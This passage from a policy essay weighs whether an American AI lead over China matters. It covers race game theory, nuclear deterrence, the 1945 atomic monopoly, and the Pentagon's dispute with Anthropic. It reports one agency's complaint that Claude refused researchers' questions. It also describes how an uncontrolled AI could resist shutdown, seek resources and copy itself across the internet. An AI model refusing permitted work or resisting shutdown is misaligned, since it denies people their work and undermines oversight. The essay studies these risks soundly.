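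Running more models cannot always make up for lower quality. If a Chinese model could find a flaw in a weapons system that American models could not find at all, running ten times as many American models might not help. Heim's argument is better suited to the broad economic competition, where most jobs do not need the best model. By his reasoning, a pause in training new models would do less harm to the American position there than a cap on all computing or a ban on new data centers, because it would leave American chips free to run existing models, perhaps more of them than before. The cap or the ban would reduce what he considers the main American advantage, as would selling China more chips.

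An economic lead gives a state power over others mainly when they depend on what it supplies and fear losing access. Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI models create much of this dependence. Models have few of the network effects that keep people on a social media platform, and customers switch between them for price and convenience. A government also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Chips create more dependence because very few companies can make the best ones. The United States did use a lead in AI to change Malaysia's policy when it made a threat over chip shipments, but the lead was in hardware, and a pause in training models would not have weakened the threat.

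### How a lead could become decisive

The best argument for a decisive lead starts from recursive self-improvement. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI seems likely to bring a century of technological progress in a decade, ten times the usual speed, if nobody agrees to slow down. Suppose a country reaches this stage seven months before its rival. By the time the rival gets there, the leader will have made as much progress as used to take 70 months, or nearly six years.

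Six years of technology would be a large military advantage, though probably not an overwhelming one. If progress sped up a hundredfold, the same seven months would amount to 58 years, the gap between an army of 1945 and one of 1887, which had no aircraft or tanks. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The article considers a "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defenses, disable an enemy's command systems and outwit anything the enemy had.

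To dominate a nuclear power, a state leading in AI would also need to escape retaliation. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, lists three ways some theorists think AI might make that possible. It could help find and destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or improve missile defenses. Leopold Aschenbrenner has described the first, with sensors that locate the weapons and billions of tiny drones that disable them. If he is right, according to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, the first country with this ability would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute from other countries or annex them. The institute's writers are unsure that he is right.

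If a lead in AI can become decisive, a short restriction at the wrong moment could do permanent harm. That possibility also answers the objection that leads in AI have never lasted long, because the leader would need to stay ahead only long enough to use its advantage.

### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor fails because AI has no finish line. The United States won the space race when it landed people on the Moon, but no comparable event would end a competition in AI, because the country that was behind could keep working and catch up. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation credibly enough to keep it subordinate. They argue that anyone who has that in mind should say so openly, because voters might not support it.

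Arbel and Tokson also think that knowledge of AI spreads too quickly for leads to last. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first, though OpenAI had kept its methods secret. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in two technologies, stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Both depend on huge investment and on manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper.

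The chip machines are an awkward exception for them, since AI runs on the chips those machines make. The knowledge spreads much faster than the means of using it. That supports Heim's view that the lasting American advantage is in compute. It also weakens Arbel and Tokson's claim that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems started improving themselves, because a competitor with far less compute would run far fewer AI researchers. But they expect electricity to become a bottleneck eventually, and China is strong there. They write that in 2024 China added more generating capacity than the entire American grid has. That figure is hard to reconcile with China's total output, which is only about twice America's, but China has certainly been building much faster.

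### Countermeasures to a disarming strike

Fearon's argument rests on nuclear weapons and does not depend on how fast AI spreads. A state once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear state can destroy them even while losing the war. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and about 7 per cent of America's, and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

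He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear states are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, even against a richer or better-armed opponent, unless that opponent can stop retaliation almost completely.

"Almost completely" is a very high standard. Suppose a state has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently. The chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 per cent, and on average three would survive. Even at 99.9 per cent, the chance that at least one survived would be about one in four. In practice the chances are not independent. Sinking one submarine destroys many warheads, and a cyberattack on the command network might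 stop all of them together, which makes the network the most tempting target. But no one could rehearse the whole attack, so its planners could not know how accurate their estimates were.

The defender could also adapt. It could use decoys, disconnect its launch systems more thoroughly from outside networks and choose routes at random so that no AI could predict them. Fearon mentions that a country worried about AI finding its submarines at sea could put them in a deep lake, such as Lake Baikal. A defender facing a perfect missile shield could hide nuclear devices in the attacker's country. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defenses.

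Rendall and colleagues are less reassured. They cite a comparison between humans guessing at a superintelligence's military powers and gorillas pondering how people might defeat them. They also object that a danger that is hard to imagine can still be likely. Fearon replies that if people may credit AI with any ability that physics allows, no defense can count as adequate and the discussion cannot guide policy. He adds that racing to build such an AI would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

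On the available evidence, Fearon has the better case about nuclear powers, but it depends on the defender having time to respond, and an intelligence explosion might not leave enough. His case also applies much less to countries without nuclear weapons. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and that the speed of the American response would matter. A lead of several months is far more relevant to winning a war over Taiwan than to conquering the United States.

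### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union did not make a string of concessions in those four years, which suggests that a lead in a decisive technology does not automatically bring power over others.

Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the atomic bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with when foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it, and the meeting ended without agreement. Over the next few years Stalin imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. In June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though they were not equipped to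 carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted another ten months, while American and British planes supplied the city. Soviet troops did leave northern Iran in 1946, and Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of it.

The monopoly achieved so little partly because the arsenal was small. The United States had roughly nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 two years later, and the Soviet army might have responded to an attack by overrunning Western Europe. Americans also wanted their soldiers home. Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, while spending heavily to build one. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, about four years later than it did.

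A defender of premise 5 can point out that the bomb helped to end the war with Japan and may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe. The monopoly seems to have been more useful for preventing an attack, which is usually easier than forcing a government to give something up. Truman also chose not to exploit the monopoly fully. Some Americans wanted to threaten war before the Soviets had their own bomb, and a more ruthless government might have done so. His restraint therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks Beijing would be more ruthless.

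Slow production would not limit a lead in AI as it limited the American nuclear lead in 1945. Making enough plutonium for one bomb took months, whereas a state with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a new model as soon as it has one. But today's rival has a nuclear arsenal, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1945.

### Hegseth on speed and "imperfect alignment"

The Trump administration applies this reasoning most directly to its own armed forces. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for what he called "Military AI Dominance" at the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. In it he called moving too slowly a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" and wrote that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He wanted commanders to treat adoption rates as decisive. GovCIO's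 *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that he also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI.

Hegseth means a lead in using AI, so his claim fits Ding's argument better than most talk of a race does. His under secretary Emil Michael has likewise said the department has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Hegseth is probably right about many systems. If a program that forecasts demand for spare parts is slightly wrong, someone can correct it the following week, and the army loses more by waiting two years for a perfect one.

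The claim is much weaker for weapons that choose their own targets. A mistake there can kill allied soldiers or civilians, or start a fight that no commander wanted. Hegseth's sentence treats alignment as something an army trades for power, but a weapon gives commanders less power if it doesn't reliably do what they intend. If an enemy learned how to confuse such a weapon, the state that used it more widely could end up at a disadvantage.

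### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which brought a dispute with Anthropic to a head. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background, most of which is undisputed. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for some work forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

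Amodei gave practical reasons. He told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation.

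Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department of War had relied on two statutes. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations while it heard the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

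On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims about the other designation. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair process. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Anthropic could not remotely switch off Claude in the department's systems, and its restrictions were purely contractual. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security only days before he declared Anthropic a threat.

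The appeals court, by contrast, upheld the department's decision on the designation before it, by two votes to one, on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in that case, as the majority read it, does not require the supplier to have a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought it did require malicious intent. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at another agency. This was apparently the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin had discounted because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked with it on a fix.

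Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws, so Anthropic has defeated one designation but remains under the other. On 13 October, it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

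Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons would give the United States an advantage over China. The department's better argument was about control of its own equipment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this argument by saying that armed forces cannot base their plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a much weaker reason to bar military contractors from all business with the company.

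### Is the argument stronger for military use?

For weapons, premise 5 does not depend on an intelligence explosion or a disarming strike, because a better drone can win a battle and the territory that comes with it. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race, report that Russia and Ukraine both already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. If one side's drones must wait for a person to approve each strike while the enemy jams the radio link, that side may lose more of them. A government that expects to fight such an enemy has a serious reason not to ban autonomous weapons permanently.

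Delay also has a more direct effect when an army is fielding a weapon. A developer can often test a model while training continues, but three months of extra trials before a weapon is fielded shorten the leader's lead in fielded weapons by three months. In AI development generally, a month's delay affects a state's power much less directly, through companies, factories and armies, and may not lead to domination of a nuclear-armed state at all unless progress becomes explosive.

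A limit on use, however, differs from a limit on development. Anthropic's two restrictions did not delay its next model, so they could not have helped China's laboratories catch up. They did not leave the department without autonomous weapons either, since Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A law that bound every supplier would put the military at a greater disadvantage, and the case for it would depend on how reliable the weapons were. As models become more reliable, Amodei's stated objection to autonomous weapons should weaken, while the military disadvantage of doing without them may grow.

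Excluding Claude may have harmed the armed forces more than the restrictions did. Seventeen former national security officials made this point to the appeals court in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warned that the ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI while it competes with China, and cited the Pentagon's interest in Claude Mythos for cybersecurity.

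The rival-advantage argument hardly supports the demand for mass surveillance of Americans. Such surveillance might occasionally help to catch a Chinese spy, but it gives the United States no power over China.

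## Weighing a rival's lead against the dangers of the technology

Premise 6 is that a rival's lead would do more harm than the restriction prevents, and that no available measure avoids both harms. The two are hard to compare because loss of control over AI, the main worry of people who want to restrict frontier models, would spread beyond the country that took the risk.

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had to weigh its dangers against the risk that Germany would build one first. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but his colleagues stayed worried until the first test in July 1945. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) attributes the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb.

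### Who bears the risk

Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race to superintelligence: a rival could take the lead, the competition could start a war, and people could lose control of AI. Only the first is a reason to race. The other two grow as the race speeds up, because each side has less time for safety work and for calming a crisis.

Loss of control also differs from the usual dangers of an arms race because even the winner is left with nothing. A government that wins an ordinary race at least has the weapons, but it cannot use a superintelligence it does not control. Such a system could harm people without being hostile to them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. If it could copy itself across the internet, borders would not contain it, and Americans would be as exposed to a mistake made in Beijing as to one made in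 California.

Both sides of the debate can appeal to the danger AI poses to Americans. An American system could harm them, so American laboratories have a reason to be careful even if Chinese ones are not. But a Chinese system could harm them too, so a restriction that gives the lead to a more reckless developer could put Americans in greater danger.

Some dangers of AI are confined to the country that develops it. Stafford and colleagues note that during the Second World War the American military rapidly replaced biplanes with jets, and aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. A faulty American targeting program would be more like those aircraft than like the ignition of the atmosphere that Teller raised as a possibility. A government can make the trade-off for itself when the dangers are of this kind, and Hegseth's claim that slowness is riskier than imperfect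 alignment at least concerns his own forces.

### One contest, three games

Whether racing makes sense depends on what each country gets from each combination of choices. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with payoffs that a supporter of racing might choose. With the two countries filled in, and the American payoff first in each cell, they are:

| | China holds back | China races |
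|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and China reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

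Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change three payoffs. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing is dangerous. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. They raise the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can also make the technology safer. The contest is now a stag hunt, in which each side holds back only if it expects the other to. The frightened Chinese government in the earlier example faced the same kind of game.

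Danger has little effect in this sequence. After the first step, racing is still the better choice whatever China does, and only the smaller prize and the benefits of cooperation change the game. This is because the two philosophers subtract the danger only where both countries race, even though they argue that racing threatens the winner as well. A country racing alone can also lose control of its AI, which would harm the country that held back too.

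A small change to the original payoffs adds that danger. Suppose racing causes a catastrophe with probability *p* if one country races and 2*p* if both do, and that a catastrophe is worth −10 to each side, well below the 0 for being left behind. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, and the other payoffs are calculated in the same way. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Chance of catastrophe if one country races | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
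|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 3 | 3.7 | 1.5 | −0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 per cent | 3 | 2.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 | Stag hunt |
| 20 per cent | 3 | 1.2 | −2.8 | −2.0 | Racing is worse whatever the other does |

The prize is the same in every row, and only the perceived chance of losing control differs. The game changes when that chance reaches about 7 per cent and again at about 14 per cent. Two officials can therefore agree about China's intentions, the size of the lead and its value, and still disagree about whether to race if one puts the danger at 2 per cent and the other at 20.

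The thresholds also depend on how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a strategy paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. In the example, a government that thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe, so that both are worth 0, would race alone at any risk up to 25 per cent. If its rival was already racing, it would race too at any risk short of certainty. If catastrophe is worth −100, the two thresholds fall to about 1 and 2 per cent.

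In a stag hunt, fear of catastrophe can partly replace trust. When the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, a government in the example holds back only if it is at least 88 per cent sure that its rival will too. At 10 per cent it needs to be 60 per cent sure, and at 13 per cent only 18 per cent sure. Evidence that AI is dangerous could therefore make restraint possible between governments that barely trust each other, provided both believe the evidence.

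If only one government believes it, the result is worse. Suppose Washington puts the chance at 10 per cent and Beijing at 2 per cent. Beijing races whatever Washington does. Washington would prefer mutual restraint, but since Beijing will race, it does better by racing too (−0.4, against −1.0 if it holds back), so the less worried government decides for both. Rendall and colleagues make a related point about the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several developers determines what happens to everyone.

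The bottom row of the table depends on the further assumption that a second racer adds a lot of danger. If a racing China would create a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe on its own, the United States in this example still gains by joining the race unless doing so adds more than 15 percentage points to that risk. In response to this objection, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to do the same. That answer is reasonable on the available evidence about Beijing's aims, but it makes their conclusion depend on that evidence.

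### How a race wears safety down

Real developers choose how careful to be as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on this question starts from. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

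A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, represents how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. In return, it adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in *n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

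*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team settles on a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Neither team wants that outcome, but neither can improve its own position by being more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

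| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, when teams are less hostile to one another or when skill counts for more than recklessness. Adding competitors usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams act recklessly, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

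Teams are most careful when they know neither their own strength nor their rivals', since they cannot tell whether taking a risk would help them win. When each team knows only its own strength, a disaster requires a weak winner, and a weak team can win only if the others are weak too. When every team's strength is known to all, the danger comes from close races. Public benchmark comparisons have brought the contest between American and Chinese laboratories closer to this last case, at least for models that outsiders can run.

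This case also shows how much safety a lead allows. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* in capability and has safety level *s*. The second team can win only by being less safe than the leader by at least *Δ*. Its payoff is *s* − *Δ* if it does this and (1 − *e*)*s* if it gives up, so it stops trying when *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can therefore give up at most its whole lead for safety. At an enmity of 0.5 it can give up twice its lead, because the second team also gives up some capability for safety. Amodei's view that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down is much the same idea, but in the model the limit is also looser when the two sides fear each other less.

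The biggest weakness is the assumption that every gain in safety requires an equal loss of speed. Tests that run alongside training do not slow development, so the race to the bottom applies only to safety measures that delay it.

### Whether a bigger lead is safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker side win sometimes. A state whose performance is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99 per cent chance when *m* is 10.

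When luck decides most of the outcome, states gain little by cutting corners, so they stay careful. They usually take more risks as luck matters less. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. Once the estimates narrowed, the American government spent heavily and secrecy followed.

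Decisiveness also changes the effect of knowing a rival's strength. In a race with a lot of luck, it is safer for states to know each other's strength, because a state that can see it is far behind tends to give up. In a very decisive race between evenly matched states, this knowledge is more dangerous, because each can see that a little less safety would put it in front. In the paper's main example, the knowledge goes from safer to more dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6. Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race, but people who say that the next few months will settle everything are describing a very decisive one, and if states believe them they will take more risks.

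Two further results bear on premise 6. First, if the losing state's experiments can also cause a disaster, both states become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Safety can fall by half when neither state knows its own capability and enmity is at its maximum. Second, if autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy will choose less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, so a reckless rival is dangerous partly because it lowers the other side's standards.

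Stafford and colleagues add a choice of timing. In their model, a state can deploy a powerful technology now or wait until it understands the technology better and can use it more safely. As in the older model, a disaster is worse than losing. The state that is behind waits if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or if it has little chance of winning with what it has. In those cases, a larger lead makes the race safer.

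The opposite happens when hostility is high and the state with the weaker technology still has a decent chance of winning. That state gambles because it expects to lose if it waits. The leader may also hurry, partly to finish before its rival causes a disaster. Such a race would be safer if the lagging state caught up, because that state could then get the same performance from a technology it understood better.

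A larger lead makes a leader safer when the rival can see that it is far behind, the rival is too weak or not hostile enough to gamble, and the leader uses its advantage to improve safety. China in 2026 meets the first condition only loosely, because it is months behind and its AI models are good. If those models could win something decisive, China would be the kind of capable, frustrated competitor that is dangerous in the theoretical model. But if winning takes superintelligence, which nobody has, China has nothing yet to gamble with.

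Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity (0.3), both states hold back their most powerful version as long as deploying it carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster. When that chance falls below about 17 per cent, both deploy it at every stage of the race. An improvement from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall risk. This is less likely at high enmity, because the states are already deploying their riskiest technology and any improvement helps. The finding complicates the proposal to share safety research with Beijing. Sharing would help most if the two countries were already racing hard, but a partial advance could do harm if only the danger was holding them back.

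Nobody has tested these models against data. Emery-Xu and colleagues do fit theirs to the missile gap and the Space Race, but an author who knows how a case turned out can usually find a scenario to match it. The models are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting how much risk a government will take.

### A break-even rule

A government deciding on a restriction can set the two dangers against each other directly. Let *C* be the harm from a catastrophe and *R* the harm from a rival's lead. The restriction does more harm than good if

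*R*/*C* > (fall in the chance of catastrophe) ÷ (rise in the chance of a rival's lead)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 7 per cent and raises the chance of a rival's lead from 10 to 25 per cent. Dividing the 3-point cut by the 15-point rise gives 0.2, so the restriction does more harm than good only if the rival's lead is more than a fifth as bad as the catastrophe.

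The ratio *R*/*C* is the same quantity as enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Premises 4 and 5 affect it because *R* is an average over everything a rival might do with its lead. Suppose only one Chinese lead in ten would end in domination and the other nine would do no harm. *R* is then a tenth of the harm of domination, so domination would have to be twice as bad as the catastrophe for the restriction to be the worse choice.

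The illustration assumes that both countries would build equally safely. If a leading rival would add *x* to the chance of catastrophe, the break-even ratio falls by *x*. With *x* at 10 percentage points, the 15-point increase in the chance of rival leadership adds 1.5 points back to the chance of catastrophe, so the restriction prevents only half as much as it seemed to. With *x* at 20 points, the restriction prevents nothing and is worse than no restriction, however harmless the rival's rule would be.

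| Assumption | Net fall in the chance of catastrophe | Rise in the chance of a rival's lead | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 3 points | 15 points | 0.2 |
| Rival adds 10 points of risk when it leads | 1.5 points | 15 points | 0.1 |
| Rival adds 20 points | None | 15 points | 0 |
| Rival is safer by 10 points | 4.5 points | 15 points | 0.3 |
| Catastrophe cut from 1 to 0.7 per cent | 0.3 points | 15 points | 0.02 |
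| Catastrophe cut from 0.1 to 0.07 per cent | 0.03 points | 15 points | 0.002 |
| Mild rule that barely delays anyone | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 1 |

It isn't obvious whether *x* is positive or negative for China. Chinese laboratories probably test less before release, but their government supervises them more closely. People on both sides of the debate tend to assume the sign that supports their position.

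If catastrophe seems very unlikely, even slight concern about China is enough to reject a burdensome restriction. At a starting risk of one in a thousand, a rival's lead needs to be only a five-hundredth as bad as catastrophe to justify rejecting the restriction. Someone who counts extinction as the loss of every future generation might still accept the restriction at that level of risk, though probably few governments think that way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary, and that their payoffs do not capture this.

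Someone who fears China can also consistently support a mild rule. A rule that delays laboratories by a few days hardly changes who leads, so in the last row its harm equals its benefit only if the rival's lead is as bad as the catastrophe itself. Premise 6 is therefore much easier to defend as an objection to a long halt than as an objection to an audit.

The rule's weakness is that nobody knows the numbers it requires. Rendall and colleagues cite Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence on AI systems that seek power, in which she concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. The rise in the rival's chance of leading is just as uncertain. If it could be anything from 5 to 30 percentage points, the break-even ratio in the first row could be anything from 0.6 to 0.1. The rule is still useful for checking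 whether someone's conclusion follows from their stated beliefs.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who fears an authoritarian lead more than most, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He worried that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. That brings *R* close to *C*, since a permanent dictatorship is also an irreversible loss. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a similar view, that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not.

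Aschenbrenner accepted that loss of control was a risk. He thought a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The race models give this some support. In them, a leader can be careful if it is far enough ahead and its rival knows it is beaten, but two evenly matched rivals often cannot.

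Rendall and colleagues object that the plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and Washington then either persuaded Beijing to accept its terms or overthrew the Chinese government with tolerable losses. An American monopoly could also serve a dictator at home. The plan also assumes that the US government wants to use its lead to improve safety, whereas the Trump administration has talked about dominance and shown little concern about alignment.

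The last objection is the most damaging, because it undermines the part of the plan that the models support. A lead protects against loss of control only if the leader slows down at some point. If the leader rejects every proposal to slow down in order to preserve its lead, it takes the same risks as a country with no lead. Aschenbrenner argues for building up a lead and later using it, and officials who quote only the first half are making a different argument.

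Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models. If a slowdown delays those models, it also delays safety research, and the chance of catastrophe falls by less than advocates of a slowdown expect. Better models can also do some of the research.

### The case that racing endangers the winner

In May 2023, Katja Grace, who led a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published an article in TIME titled "AI is not an arms race". Rendall and colleagues cite her warning that AI itself could win the race while all of humanity loses. On this view, the usual comparison between a Chinese victory and an American one is wrong because it leaves out the case in which neither government is in charge afterwards.

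Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the most detailed version. They accept for the sake of argument that AI as capable as the best humans is coming soon and would let its owner dominate, but argue that racing is still against a country's own interest. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. This at least partly answers the point about learning from capable models, because faster progress brings better models to study but leaves less time to learn from each one.

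They also argue that a race makes much safety research useless. A test that finds a dangerous model helps only if the developer can then stop, and a developer determined to be first cannot. Following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, they describe safety as keeping the most advanced system within the range its developers know how to handle. On this view, racing pushes systems toward the limit of that range and leaves developers unable to slow down.

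Alignment would not remove every danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four others: deliberate misuse of aligned AI, a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AI, a series of disruptions that together break down society, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines because competitors are doing the same. Reducing several of these dangers requires laws, treaties or public debate, which faster AI does not speed up much. They also argue that an intelligence explosion, usually the best reason to expect a decisive advantage, makes it less likely that any government will hold that advantage, because control is hardest to keep when progress is fastest.

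The paper's argument against racing is strongest when neither side has properly started. It shows that a country can harm itself by racing even if its hawks are right about the value of winning. The argument is weaker on what to do about a rival that goes ahead anyway. The paper assigns the highest payoff to international cooperation, but says that judging how likely such cooperation is falls outside its scope.

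## Slowing or conditioning development without the rival's agreement

A country that restricts its own developers, alone or with its allies, has to plan for a rival that keeps developing AI. The rival-advantage argument still defeats such a policy outright only if all six premises hold. Premises 4 and 5 (that the rival would misuse a lead, and that a lead gives power over others) are equally strong whichever policy the country chooses. The strength of the other four depends on the policy, because a month of testing and a halved pace of research delay development by very different amounts and prevent different harms.

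### What conditions require in practice

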